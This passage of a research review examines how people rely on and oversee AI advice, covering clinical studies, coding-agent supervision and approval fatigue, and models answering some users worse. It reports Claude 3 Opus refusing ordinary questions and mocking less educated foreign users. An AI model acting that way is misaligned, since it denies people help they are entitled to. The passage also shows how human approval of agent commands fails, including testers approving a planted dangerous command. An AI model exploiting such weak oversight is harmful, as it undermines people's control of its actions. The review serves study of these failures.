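When Yu and colleagues used the same cases to measure both radiologists' skill and their benefit from the AI, the slope relating the two was 0.31. When they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another, the overall relation was no longer statistically significant. Radiologists who did better without the AI generally still did better with it.

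The size of the AI's error predicted harm better than any characteristic of the radiologist. Radiologists improved by 0.68 on average when the AI's probability was off by less than 20 points and got worse by 16.8 when it was off by more than 80, although only 371 predictions were off by that much. Overall, probabilities that were too high did more harm than those that were too low by the same amount.

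These results are compatible with the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which wrong suggestions misled inexperienced readers much more than experienced ones, because Yu and colleagues averaged the benefit over right and wrong advice. For example, if an AI is right 80% of the time, and a novice gains 10 points when it is right and loses 40 when it is wrong, the novice's average benefit is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 40 = 0. An expert who gains 2 points and loses 8 also has an average benefit of zero. Experience would not predict the average benefit for these two people, even though wrong advice lowers the novice's score five times as much as the expert's.

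Sometimes the least trained people gain the most from AI help. *From algorithm performance to clinical value in AI-assisted skin cancer diagnostics*, a review, describes a randomised trial in which trainees from outside dermatology were right 54.7% of the time with AI help and 30.7% without it. For all the non-expert physicians in the trial, the figures were 53.9% and 43.8%. Regression to the mean cannot explain this pattern, because the groups were based on training rather than on scores in the trial. A rule that kept inexperienced doctors from using AI would have protected them from its wrong advice, but they would have lost this gain in accuracy.

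### Reliance among pathologists

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured reliance more directly in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, once alone and again two weeks later with an AI's estimates. For half of the images in each round, the experts had ten seconds. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing.

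In 67 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, the expert crossed the threshold to agree with it. Of these changes, 29 corrected an error and 38 turned a right answer into a wrong one. An error at the threshold could affect a patient's treatment. The AI still made the experts' estimates more accurate on average, reducing their distance from the true percentage from 13.6 to 11.7 points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 points with it.

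Rosbach and colleagues call the 38 errors a 7% rate of automation bias. The over-reliance rate defined earlier would be higher because it is a share of fewer cases. But the AI may not have caused all 38 errors. No group repeated the task without the AI, and some experts would probably have crossed the threshold anyway on a second look.

Reliance, measured with a variant of the weight of advice, averaged 0.51. It fell by 0.06 with each level up a four-level scale of experience, or by 0.18 between people with less than five years in the field and people with more than 15. However, only two of the 28 experts were in the lowest group, and 15 were in the highest. Lower reliance also means using less of the AI's good advice, so the most experienced experts did not necessarily make fewer of the 38 errors.

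Experts who were more confident in their estimates before they had the AI relied on it slightly less, while those who were more confident in their final estimates had relied on it more. If a hospital asked doctors how certain they were only after they had seen the AI's advice, it could mistake confidence that came from the advice for independent confidence.

The same people relied on the AI more under time pressure, with average reliance rising from 0.48 to 0.54. In each condition, 19 right answers turned wrong, but those estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it.

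### Expertise in the task and expertise in coding

A coding agent writes and runs software on a user's instructions, so the user has to set a goal and judge the result as well as accept or reject advice. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A Claude model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if they knew exactly which accounting rules a script had to enforce.

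Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of their sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users with intermediate expertise or above. Verified success required evidence such as passing tests or the user's confirmation. So most of the difference was between users who knew little about a task and those who knew it reasonably well. When sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of them without having produced any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

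Occupation made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Under a looser definition that included partial success, the rates were 89% and 88%. Like the radiologists' years of experience, occupation was a poor predictor of how well people worked with the AI.

These data are weaker evidence about who is misled than about who gets work done. A session could count as a success even if a novice happily accepted code with a hidden security flaw. The same kind of model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, and one sign of expertise was whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. A user could therefore look less expert because the session went badly for other reasons. The researchers compared sessions of similar type and value, which accounts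 for some differences in the tasks people chose but not for this possible bias in the expertise ratings.

Experts may be better at noticing an AI's mistakes, but they can also leave it to do more work between checks. Claude took about 12 actions on average for each instruction from an expert, compared with five for a novice.

### When the AI gives some people worse answers

All these studies gave people of different skill the same AI. A chatbot can also respond to clues about who is asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies of invented users before multiple-choice questions. The biographies varied in education, English proficiency and country. One set of 1,000 questions came from science exams, and in one of the experiments the models answered these percentages correctly:

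| Invented user | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| US, more educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| US, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iran, more educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iran, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude 3 Opus failed to answer 4.4% of the questions correctly when it was given no biography of the user, and 30.7% when the biography described a less educated Iranian. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed in this experiment, but it fell by two or three points for less educated users in another. Llama 3-8B did worse with every biography than with none, and worse for the more educated American than for the less educated one, which is better evidence that extra text confused the model than that it penalised low education. The wording of the biographies also seems to have mattered, since Claude's accuracy was about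 80% with different biographies of less educated Iranians.

Some of the failures were refusals. Across both question sets, Claude declined to answer less educated foreign users 10.9% of the time, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. It refused to tell one of these users which day of the menstrual cycle ovulation usually occurs on, but answered the same question correctly for other users. Of the responses to less educated users that Poole-Dayan and colleagues examined, 43.7% contained condescending or mocking language, and some imitated broken English.

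If a user got worse answers and was also less able to reject them, the two effects would multiply. Suppose one user gets wrong answers 5% of the time and accepts 40% of them, while another gets them 10% of the time and accepts 80%. The first accepts 20 wrong answers per 1,000 questions and the second accepts 80. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warn that the people who get the worst answers may be the least able to recognise them, but they tested invented users, so they could not show whether real people would be misled.

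Tests on newer models show a less uniform pattern. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) studied 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The researchers used a language model to translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English of varying fluency. When a request was one point higher on one of their four-point fluency scales, the response scored 0.04 to 0.14 points higher for quality on a five-point scale. Responses from a model ten times larger scored about 0.21 points higher. The models did not copy spelling mistakes into their responses, but they did mirror weak organisation and limited vocabulary, which is a disadvantage for someone who wants help with those things.

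Some of this effect may have little to do with English. One of the scales that mattered most was "content", where a low score meant the request was vague or poorly developed. A fluent speaker who wrote a vague request might also get a poor response. The quality scores came from another language model, whose ratings correlated at 0.55 with those of two human judges.

The language of a question can also affect the quality of the answer. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) reports that models gave worse answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew than in English, Chinese or Brazilian Portuguese. To check whether the scoring model was simply biased against Hindi, the researchers translated some answers between English and Hindi, in both directions. Answers originally written in English scored higher even after translation into Hindi.

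How a user reveals their identity can change how a model responds. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested two open-weight models on sensitive topics such as race and religion. The models refused more often when users said they were Black, but almost never refused requests written in African American Vernacular English. Responses to the dialect requests were also less sanitised, which could expose users to more hostile content. Haq and Saldías wrote these requests with help from a language model, and only the instruction was in dialect, so real speakers might get different results.

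People of lower social status do not always get worse answers. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), which tested predictions of drug side effects, reports that a medical version of Llama was less accurate for users with postgraduate degrees than for those with little education. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026), a small audit of career advice, found differences in tone between identity groups but no refusals for any of them. Most of these tests used older or smaller models, so they cannot show how the leading chatbots of late 2026 treat the same users. Developers would have to test each new model, because the size and direction of the gap between groups can change from one model to another.

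### Predicting who will be misled

Knowledge of the particular task has the strongest evidence as a protection against wrong advice. Readers with more of it were misled less in the mammogram experiment, as were physicians compared with students in dermatology, though less clearly. Job title and years of service are poor measures of this knowledge, and neither they nor earlier use of AI tools reliably predicted which radiologists would benefit from AI assistance. General skill is a doubtful predictor, since Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between high and low performers in telling good advice from bad. Some models can give worse answers to users with limited education or English, whatever those users then do with the answers. Nearly all of these tests covered single tasks or answers, so they provide little evidence about users in psychological distress, for whom the danger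 can build up over a conversation.

Yu and colleagues therefore suggest measuring how each radiologist responds to an AI before deciding whether to provide it. Finding out who is easily misled would take many cases. Suppose a doctor's true rate of over-reliance is 30%. To estimate it to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, a hospital needs about 81 cases in which the doctor starts out right and the AI is wrong. If the AI errs in 10% of cases and the doctor is right in 70% of those, the hospital would have to record about 1,150 ordinary cases. By comparison, the lay people in the dermatology experiment saw two wrong predictions each. A hospital could use fewer cases by planting more errors among them, but a doctor who notices that the AI is often wrong may check it more carefully in the test than at work.

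## Do people notice when an AI becomes less reliable?

When an AI starts to make more mistakes, its users can limit the harm by accepting less of its advice. To do that, they have to notice that a particular answer is wrong or that the AI makes mistakes more often than it used to. Experiments suggest that nurses and physicians often miss both.

### Misleading predictions in intensive care

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods, engineering researchers at Ohio State University, describe testing how nurses respond to AI predictions of varying quality. In their study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases. They worked without AI, with the AI's estimate of the chance that a patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or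 with both. Participants rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10, and they performed well if they gave higher ratings to the emergency patients and lower ratings to the others.

Participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. A drop of 100% would mean that they no longer told the two apart, and a larger drop would mean that they worried more about patients who weren't emergencies than about those who were.

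The participants could have caught some of these errors, because the AI struggled with cases that nurses handled easily on their own. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), performance collapsed even when the accompanying data did not support the prediction. Rayo said the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the annotations.

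Most participants were undergraduates, and the largest effects came from the AI's best and worst predictions rather than its typical ones. Ten cases were also too few to show whether nurses would eventually learn to distrust a bad system.

### A heart-sound system that fails in stages

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) made an AI's advice less accurate while people were using it. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The article calls the participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. All of them read that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but the researchers had edited its advice so that it was right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none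 of the last ten.

In the first stage, participants with the AI were right 81.5% of the time, below the AI's 90%. When the AI's accuracy fell to 60% and then 50%, they did better than the AI but worse than participants did unaided. In the last stage, they were right 58.3% of the time. Unaided accuracy, which the researchers measured in half of the participants, did not change significantly between stages, so harder recordings probably did not cause the decline.

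Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) said without being asked that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed a decline. The direct question may have led some people to reinterpret what they had heard, so fewer than 18 may have noticed in time to act on it.

Half of the participants had to record their own answer before they saw the AI's. Schlicker and colleagues expected this rule, a form of cognitive forcing that makes people think first, to help. But in the last stage, the group that answered first was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the group that saw the AI's advice first. Each group had 24 people and individuals differed widely, so the 95% confidence interval for this gap is wide, from about −2 to 27 points. This is weak evidence that cognitive forcing reduced accuracy,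 but it makes a large benefit in this stage unlikely.

Participants may have missed the decline because they had so little to go on. In the trials that Schlicker and colleagues describe, nobody told them the right answer, so their main clue was how often the AI disagreed with them. If a person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability p and their errors are independent, they disagree on a yes-or-no question at the rate

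h(1 − p) + (1 − h)p

Someone who is right 75% of the time would disagree with the AI on an average of 3 out of 10 recordings when its accuracy is 90%, 4.5 when it is 60% and 5 when it is 50%. An increase that small could easily be due to chance. The average reaches 7.5 only when the AI is always wrong. Someone who is guessing, and so is right 50% of the time, disagrees with the AI half the time however accurate it is. The people who most need an AI's help are therefore the least able to notice its failure from how often they disagree with it.

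A disagreement with the AI also doesn't show who is wrong, and participants who had read that it was 96% accurate had reason to blame themselves. In the group that answered first, participants became less confident in those first answers over the stages, although the answers did not become less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that physicians questioned their own judgement rather than the AI. The evidence for this is mixed, because on five-point scales trust in the AI fell about as much (from 3.40 to 3.03) as confidence in final answers (from 3.39 to 3.04), although confidence fell earlier. Participants seem to have reacted to the decline, even if few could identify it.

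### Feedback that contradicts the AI

People might do better if they could see the results of their decisions. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 people who said they worked as doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of them highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 less sensitive. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

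The patients' labels had no bearing on whether they recovered. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. After the last patient, doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Share treated: "highly sensitive" | Share treated: "less sensitive" | Rated effectiveness: "highly sensitive" | Rated effectiveness: "less sensitive" | Correct rating |
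|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug works | 89% | 56% | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug does nothing | 78% | 37% | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

When the drug worked, the doctors' choices made the labels look right. A doctor who treated patients at the average rates would see about 65% of the "highly sensitive" group recover, compared with 48% of the other group, only because more people in the first group got the drug. Comparing treated patients with untreated ones would have exposed the error, but this doctor would have had only about three untreated "highly sensitive" patients to compare. To test the label properly, a doctor would have to withhold a promising drug from the patients who supposedly needed it most.

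This cannot explain the second experiment, where both groups recovered equally often. But a doctor who gave the drug at the average rates would see about 16 treated patients recover in the "highly sensitive" group and eight in the other. Someone who counted these recoveries, and forgot that untreated patients recovered just as often, would conclude that the drug worked, and worked better for the first group. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality. Doctors who gave the drug more often also tended to rate it as more effective, which fits this explanation.

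These results may reflect how people respond to labels more than how they respond to AI. In an earlier study by the same researchers, members of the public made the same mistakes with a classification that the instructions did not attribute to an AI. In the first of the new experiments, neither doctors' attitudes to AI nor their ratings of its reliability predicted how often they gave the drug. In practice, doctors would also know more about their patients than a label and whether they recovered.

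### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A person who cannot tell whether an AI is right can still decline to answer. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people that measured how often they declined. The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

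In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could ask the AI declined 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments added money for some participants, who gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know". Each cell below gives the percentage of questions without payment and then with it:

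| Experiment | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", AI | Right, no AI | Right, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on request, payment rule stated once | 17 → 21 | 1 → 2 | 28 → 33 | 10 → 17 |
| AI on request, rule repeated at each question | 32 → 41 | 2 → 8 | 28 → 27 | 11 → 16 |
| AI answer shown automatically, rule repeated | 35 → 39 | 1 → 7 | 27 → 27 | 7 → 14 |

People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have got questions wrong that they would have got right without it. They were also much more confident. Without payment, average confidence was 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without it.

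Payment made people more careful. When the rule appeared at each question, participants asked for advice on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, down from 5.3, and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on "I don't know" answers, but they found no significant evidence that it did. They conclude that AI makes people less willing, rather than less able, to use their own judgement.

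Even so, the incentive was far from enough to remove the problem. Answering makes money on average only if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment with repeated reminders and advice on request, people with AI got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, and lost an average of 6 cents a question. People without AI lost about half a cent a question.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that relying on the AI cannot have been sensible, because its advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that. Leading models such as GPT-5.5 often answered five of the six questions correctly, so a person used to such a chatbot could reasonably have expected good advice. The experiments show that people rarely said "I don't know" when this expectation was wrong, but not how often they would say it with an AI that is usually right.

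### How people learn what to expect

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tracked how such expectations form. In their study, 240 people did ten rounds of each of three tasks with what appeared to be one AI. It was right 30% of the time when finding grammar errors, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each round, people chose whether to let the AI answer, saw the correct answer and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

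The researchers compared these estimates with those of an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For an AI that has been right c times and wrong f times, the ideal estimate is

(S·m + c) / (S + c + f)

Here m is the person's initial estimate and S is its weight, expressed as a number of earlier observations. Someone who starts at 80% with S = 10 should drop 7.3 points, to 72.7%, after one failure. On average, participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have, which would be less than four points in this example.

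The average does not show how much the changes varied from one occasion to the next. In a reanalysis of the same data, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, found that 67.3% of the estimates did not change after feedback, while those that did change moved by nearly the ideal amount. People may have learned something even when they left an estimate unchanged, since they may round their answers or tire of adjusting them. But participants who never changed an estimate ended an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for the rest. People were more likely to change their estimate when there was a bigger gap between what they expected and what happened.

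The formula also suggests how a long good record can hide a decline. Suppose a doctor has seen an AI get 960 of 1,000 cases right, and its accuracy then falls to 60%. After 50 more cases, 30 of them right, the ideal estimate is still 94.3%, because the formula assumes that the AI's accuracy never changes. A doctor who suspected a change would give recent cases more weight, but would first need a reason to suspect it.

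People also carried their expectations from one task to another. Those whose estimates were ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with estimates three to four points higher. Biswas and colleagues think that people form one overall impression of an AI instead of a separate one for each task, and that using a single interface for many tasks encourages this. They treat a complete reset as the rational response, which seems too strict, because a better model is often better at many things, so success at one task is some evidence about the next. In this experiment, though, accuracy depended only on the task, so a good run with pictures led people to expect too much from the grammar checker.

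Seeing an AI fail can also have only a modest effect on how much people use it. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI draw ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, which would each earn them 50 cents if the AI succeeded. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. People who expected the AI to keep succeeding at the same rate, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. Between one error and five, bids therefore fell by about 6 cents instead of 20. The comparison is rough because success also depended on the instructions that participants wrote for the AI.

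Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but the difference in bids was small and not statistically significant. If the same is true elsewhere, people may not treat a failure on a simple task as a special warning.

### When an update moves the errors

Some users do learn where an AI fails. An update can then make what they learned wrong, even if it makes the AI more accurate. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor using an AI that predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. The doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients.

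Suppose the old version makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, all on younger patients. The doctor checks those patients' cases and catches 80% of the errors, so ten get through. The new version makes 20 errors, all on elderly patients, whose cases the doctor does not check, so all 20 get through. The new version makes 60% fewer errors, but twice as many affect patients.

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with a game in which online workers judged whether objects were defective. Workers could accept the advice of an AI called Marvin or work out the answer themselves. Accepting gained them 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost them 16 if it was wrong, while working out the answer gained them nothing. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting everything earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares. Halfway through the 150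 objects, an update raised Marvin's accuracy to 85%.

Workers earned more after the update if it removed errors without adding new kinds, so that Marvin now failed only on small blue squares. If the update made Marvin more accurate but brought new kinds of error, workers had to learn its weaknesses again, and at least until they adjusted, they earned less than workers whose AI had not changed.

Bansal and colleagues also measured what share of an old model's correct answers a new model keeps. They trained old models on 200 examples and new ones on 5,000 to predict reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The new models performed better overall but kept only 40% to 76% of the old models' correct answers. A developer can raise this share by penalizing the new model during training for each error on a case that the old model got right. A small penalty reduced accuracy only slightly in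 these tests, but a large one could reduce it more.

Telling users about an update may not be enough. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites one study in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and another in which a simple notice of an update helped restore trust after failures. Such a notice could make matters worse if it restores trust without showing users where the new errors are. A chatbot's new errors may also be harder to learn than in Marvin's case, where workers could see an object's colour and shape and learned the result at once.

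### Sudden failures and slow decline

The heart-sound experiment shows that people with medical training can overlook a severe failure when they have only their own judgement to check the AI against. It cannot show how long a hospital would take to notice a gradual decline, because the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to zero within 40 recordings. The stages always came in the same order, so tiredness may have contributed to the result. In the last stage, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra warning, so the effect of the mismatch cannot be separated from that of the wrong advice.

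A slow decline could be easier to notice in some ways, because doctors would have months instead of minutes, they would learn how some patients fared, and they could compare notes with colleagues. But each step would be smaller, feedback would come late or not at all, and people might check less as they got used to the system.

Large drops in accuracy are much easier to detect than small ones. Someone would need roughly 20 cases with confirmed answers from before the change and 20 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 96% to 60%, at the usual 5% significance level. They would need about 280 from each period for a fall from 96% to 90%. One doctor might take years to collect that many, but a hospital that pooled all its doctors' records could have them within weeks. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers, who can track an AI's results across many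 patients, share the job of detecting malfunctions with the physicians who use it.

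## How do people's use and checking of an AI change with practice?

Even when an AI's reliability stays the same, its users may check it more or less as they get used to it. They may learn where it goes wrong, or that checking is usually a waste of time. Some people stop using the AI altogether after some experience with it. The largest records of these changes come from coding agents, and the best trials come from medicine.

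### Supervising a coding agent

In early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default to approve each command before it ran. Users could instead turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent if they disliked what it was doing. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (the work that follows an instruction), compared with 5% for new users.

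Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users who approve each step have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That could be better supervision, because it saves the user's attention for when it is needed. Anthropic also notes that some users may have changed the default setting simply out of preference.

The same figures are also consistent with experienced users supervising the agent less. Someone who has turned on automatic approval can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so interruptions could become more common even if users watched no more closely. Longer turns also give people more time to interrupt. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions as new users' turns, the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns would be a slight fall in interruptions per action. As The Decoder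 points out, even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening.

Interruptions are a poor measure of safety. Users most often interrupted the agent to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users stopped it because they already had what they needed. An interruption can also come too late, such as after the agent has deleted a database. To choose between the two interpretations, researchers would need to know what share of harmful actions each group stopped, and neither approval rates nor interruption rates measure that.

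The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The approval data cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February averaged about five a day. People who dislike giving an agent freedom may never use it that much. Practice probably explains part of the rise in automatic approval, but comparing heavy users with beginners cannot show how much.

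The length of an agent's longest turns seems to depend on users' behaviour as well as the model's ability. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose steadily rather than jumping with each new model, and Anthropic attributes this partly to users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks. The typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds, so the change involved a small part of the agent's use.

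### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person is asked to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93%. A perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading.

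Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts, so they have evidently not fallen into a habit of agreeing to everything. But a plan gives a person more to disagree with, and rejecting one may just be a way of asking for changes. Some of the difference would probably remain even if users read every permission prompt carefully.

Many users also turn off some or all of the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these rules allow any Python program to run, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off entirely.

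Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to find out what people miss. The testers knew that they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. The command would not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

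Testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The later figure is close to the 3% of ordinary prompts that Claude Code's users reject, so by then testers may have barely distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones. But fatigue during the session cannot explain most of the misses, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. They may have been used to clicking "approve" in their ordinary work, failed to recognise the danger or cared little about what happened in a test.

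The number of prompts may not fully explain the decline. Anthropic does not report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it appeared at about the same time in every session, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts would be those who clicked fastest, and they may have been less careful from the start.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code or data at risk. A developer might look harder at a command that could destroy a week of their own work. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that about 14% of people are reliably careful or that everyone is careful about 14% of the time. Choosing reviewers carefully would help an employer only in the first case. Anthropic also published the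 experiment to defend its decision to make automated checks the default in its product instead of user approval.

Approving prompts without reading them can make sense for the user, as Lijo's model of checking would predict. Suppose that reading a prompt properly takes ten seconds and that one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. A user who read every prompt would spend about 2.8 hours reading for each dangerous command they came across. If the average dangerous command took less time than that to put right, reading the prompts would take more time than it saved. The calculation is very different for a command that deletes a company's customer records, but the user can't identify such a command without reading the prompt.

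Tired reviewers may also add little to an automated check. The check missed 116 commands, and the testers rejected only six of them (5%), so the two together would still have missed 110. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the check blocked. But Anthropic concedes that switching to the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

### A stethoscope that doctors stopped using

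Developers who switched off permission prompts kept using the AI without that check, whereas many British general practitioners stopped using an AI stethoscope. Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026), in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, randomly assigned 205 general practices either to receive the stethoscopes and training or to carry on as usual. The device records the heart's sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds. Three algorithms then indicate whether the patient may have a weakly pumping heart (one form of heart failure), atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) or valve disease.

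The main analysis was by intention to treat, so it compared all patients at practices that received the device with all patients at practices that did not, whether or not anyone used it. The rate of new heart-failure diagnoses in practices with the device was 0.94 times the rate in the others (95% confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Because the practices that received the device were chosen at random, this comparison gives a fair estimate of what happens when a health service hands it out and some of the devices go unused.

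A per-use comparison compares patients whom doctors examined with the device to similar patients examined without it. The British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds* reports that patients examined with the device were 2.33 times as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure within 12 months, 3.45 times as likely to be diagnosed with atrial fibrillation and 1.92 times as likely to be diagnosed with valve disease. These figures are closer to what the device might achieve if doctors used it, but the patients were not selected at random. Hinze explains in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined* that the researchers matched them to similar patients from the control group. Matching can allow for age or medical history, but probably not for everything a doctor notices about a patient. If doctors used the device more often on patients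 who looked unwell, they would find more disease in that group even if the device made no difference.

The research team attributes the gap between the two results to too few doctors using the stethoscope. After 12 months, 70% of the practices that had received it used it rarely or not at all. In Medcalf's *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, Kelshiker says that use fell in some practices because the device added steps to routine care and did not work well with electronic health records.

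Low use may not explain the whole gap. The 12,725 examinations covered at most 1.8% of the patients registered at those practices. If these patients had been at average risk, a 2.33-fold increase among them would have raised the overall rate of heart-failure diagnoses by only about 2.4%, which the trial could not have detected. But doctors were using the device on people with breathlessness, fatigue or swollen legs, whose risk was probably higher. If the examined patients would have accounted for 10% of all heart-failure diagnoses without the device, the same increase would have raised the overall rate by about 13%, well above the 2% at the top of the confidence interval. The device probably helped some patients, but the figure of 2.33 may also reflect doctors' skill in choosing whom to examine.

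Two-thirds of the people the stethoscope flagged for heart failure did not have it. Parasuraman and Riley would have expected so many false alarms to discourage doctors from using the device. But the doctors blamed the extra work, so the trial does not show whether they would have kept using a more accurate device that required the same extra steps.

### Do doctors lose skill?

Doctors who keep using an AI may come to perform worse without it, which researchers call deskilling. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the video during a colonoscopy. The clinics used the AI only on some days. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

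Before the AI arrived, these doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without the AI. That is a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to the AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when an AI was helping.

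The study had no group of doctors who never used the AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on January 1, 2022, in the middle of the second period. The clinics used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the season could also have affected the results. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' sex and for whether they were over 60, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy.

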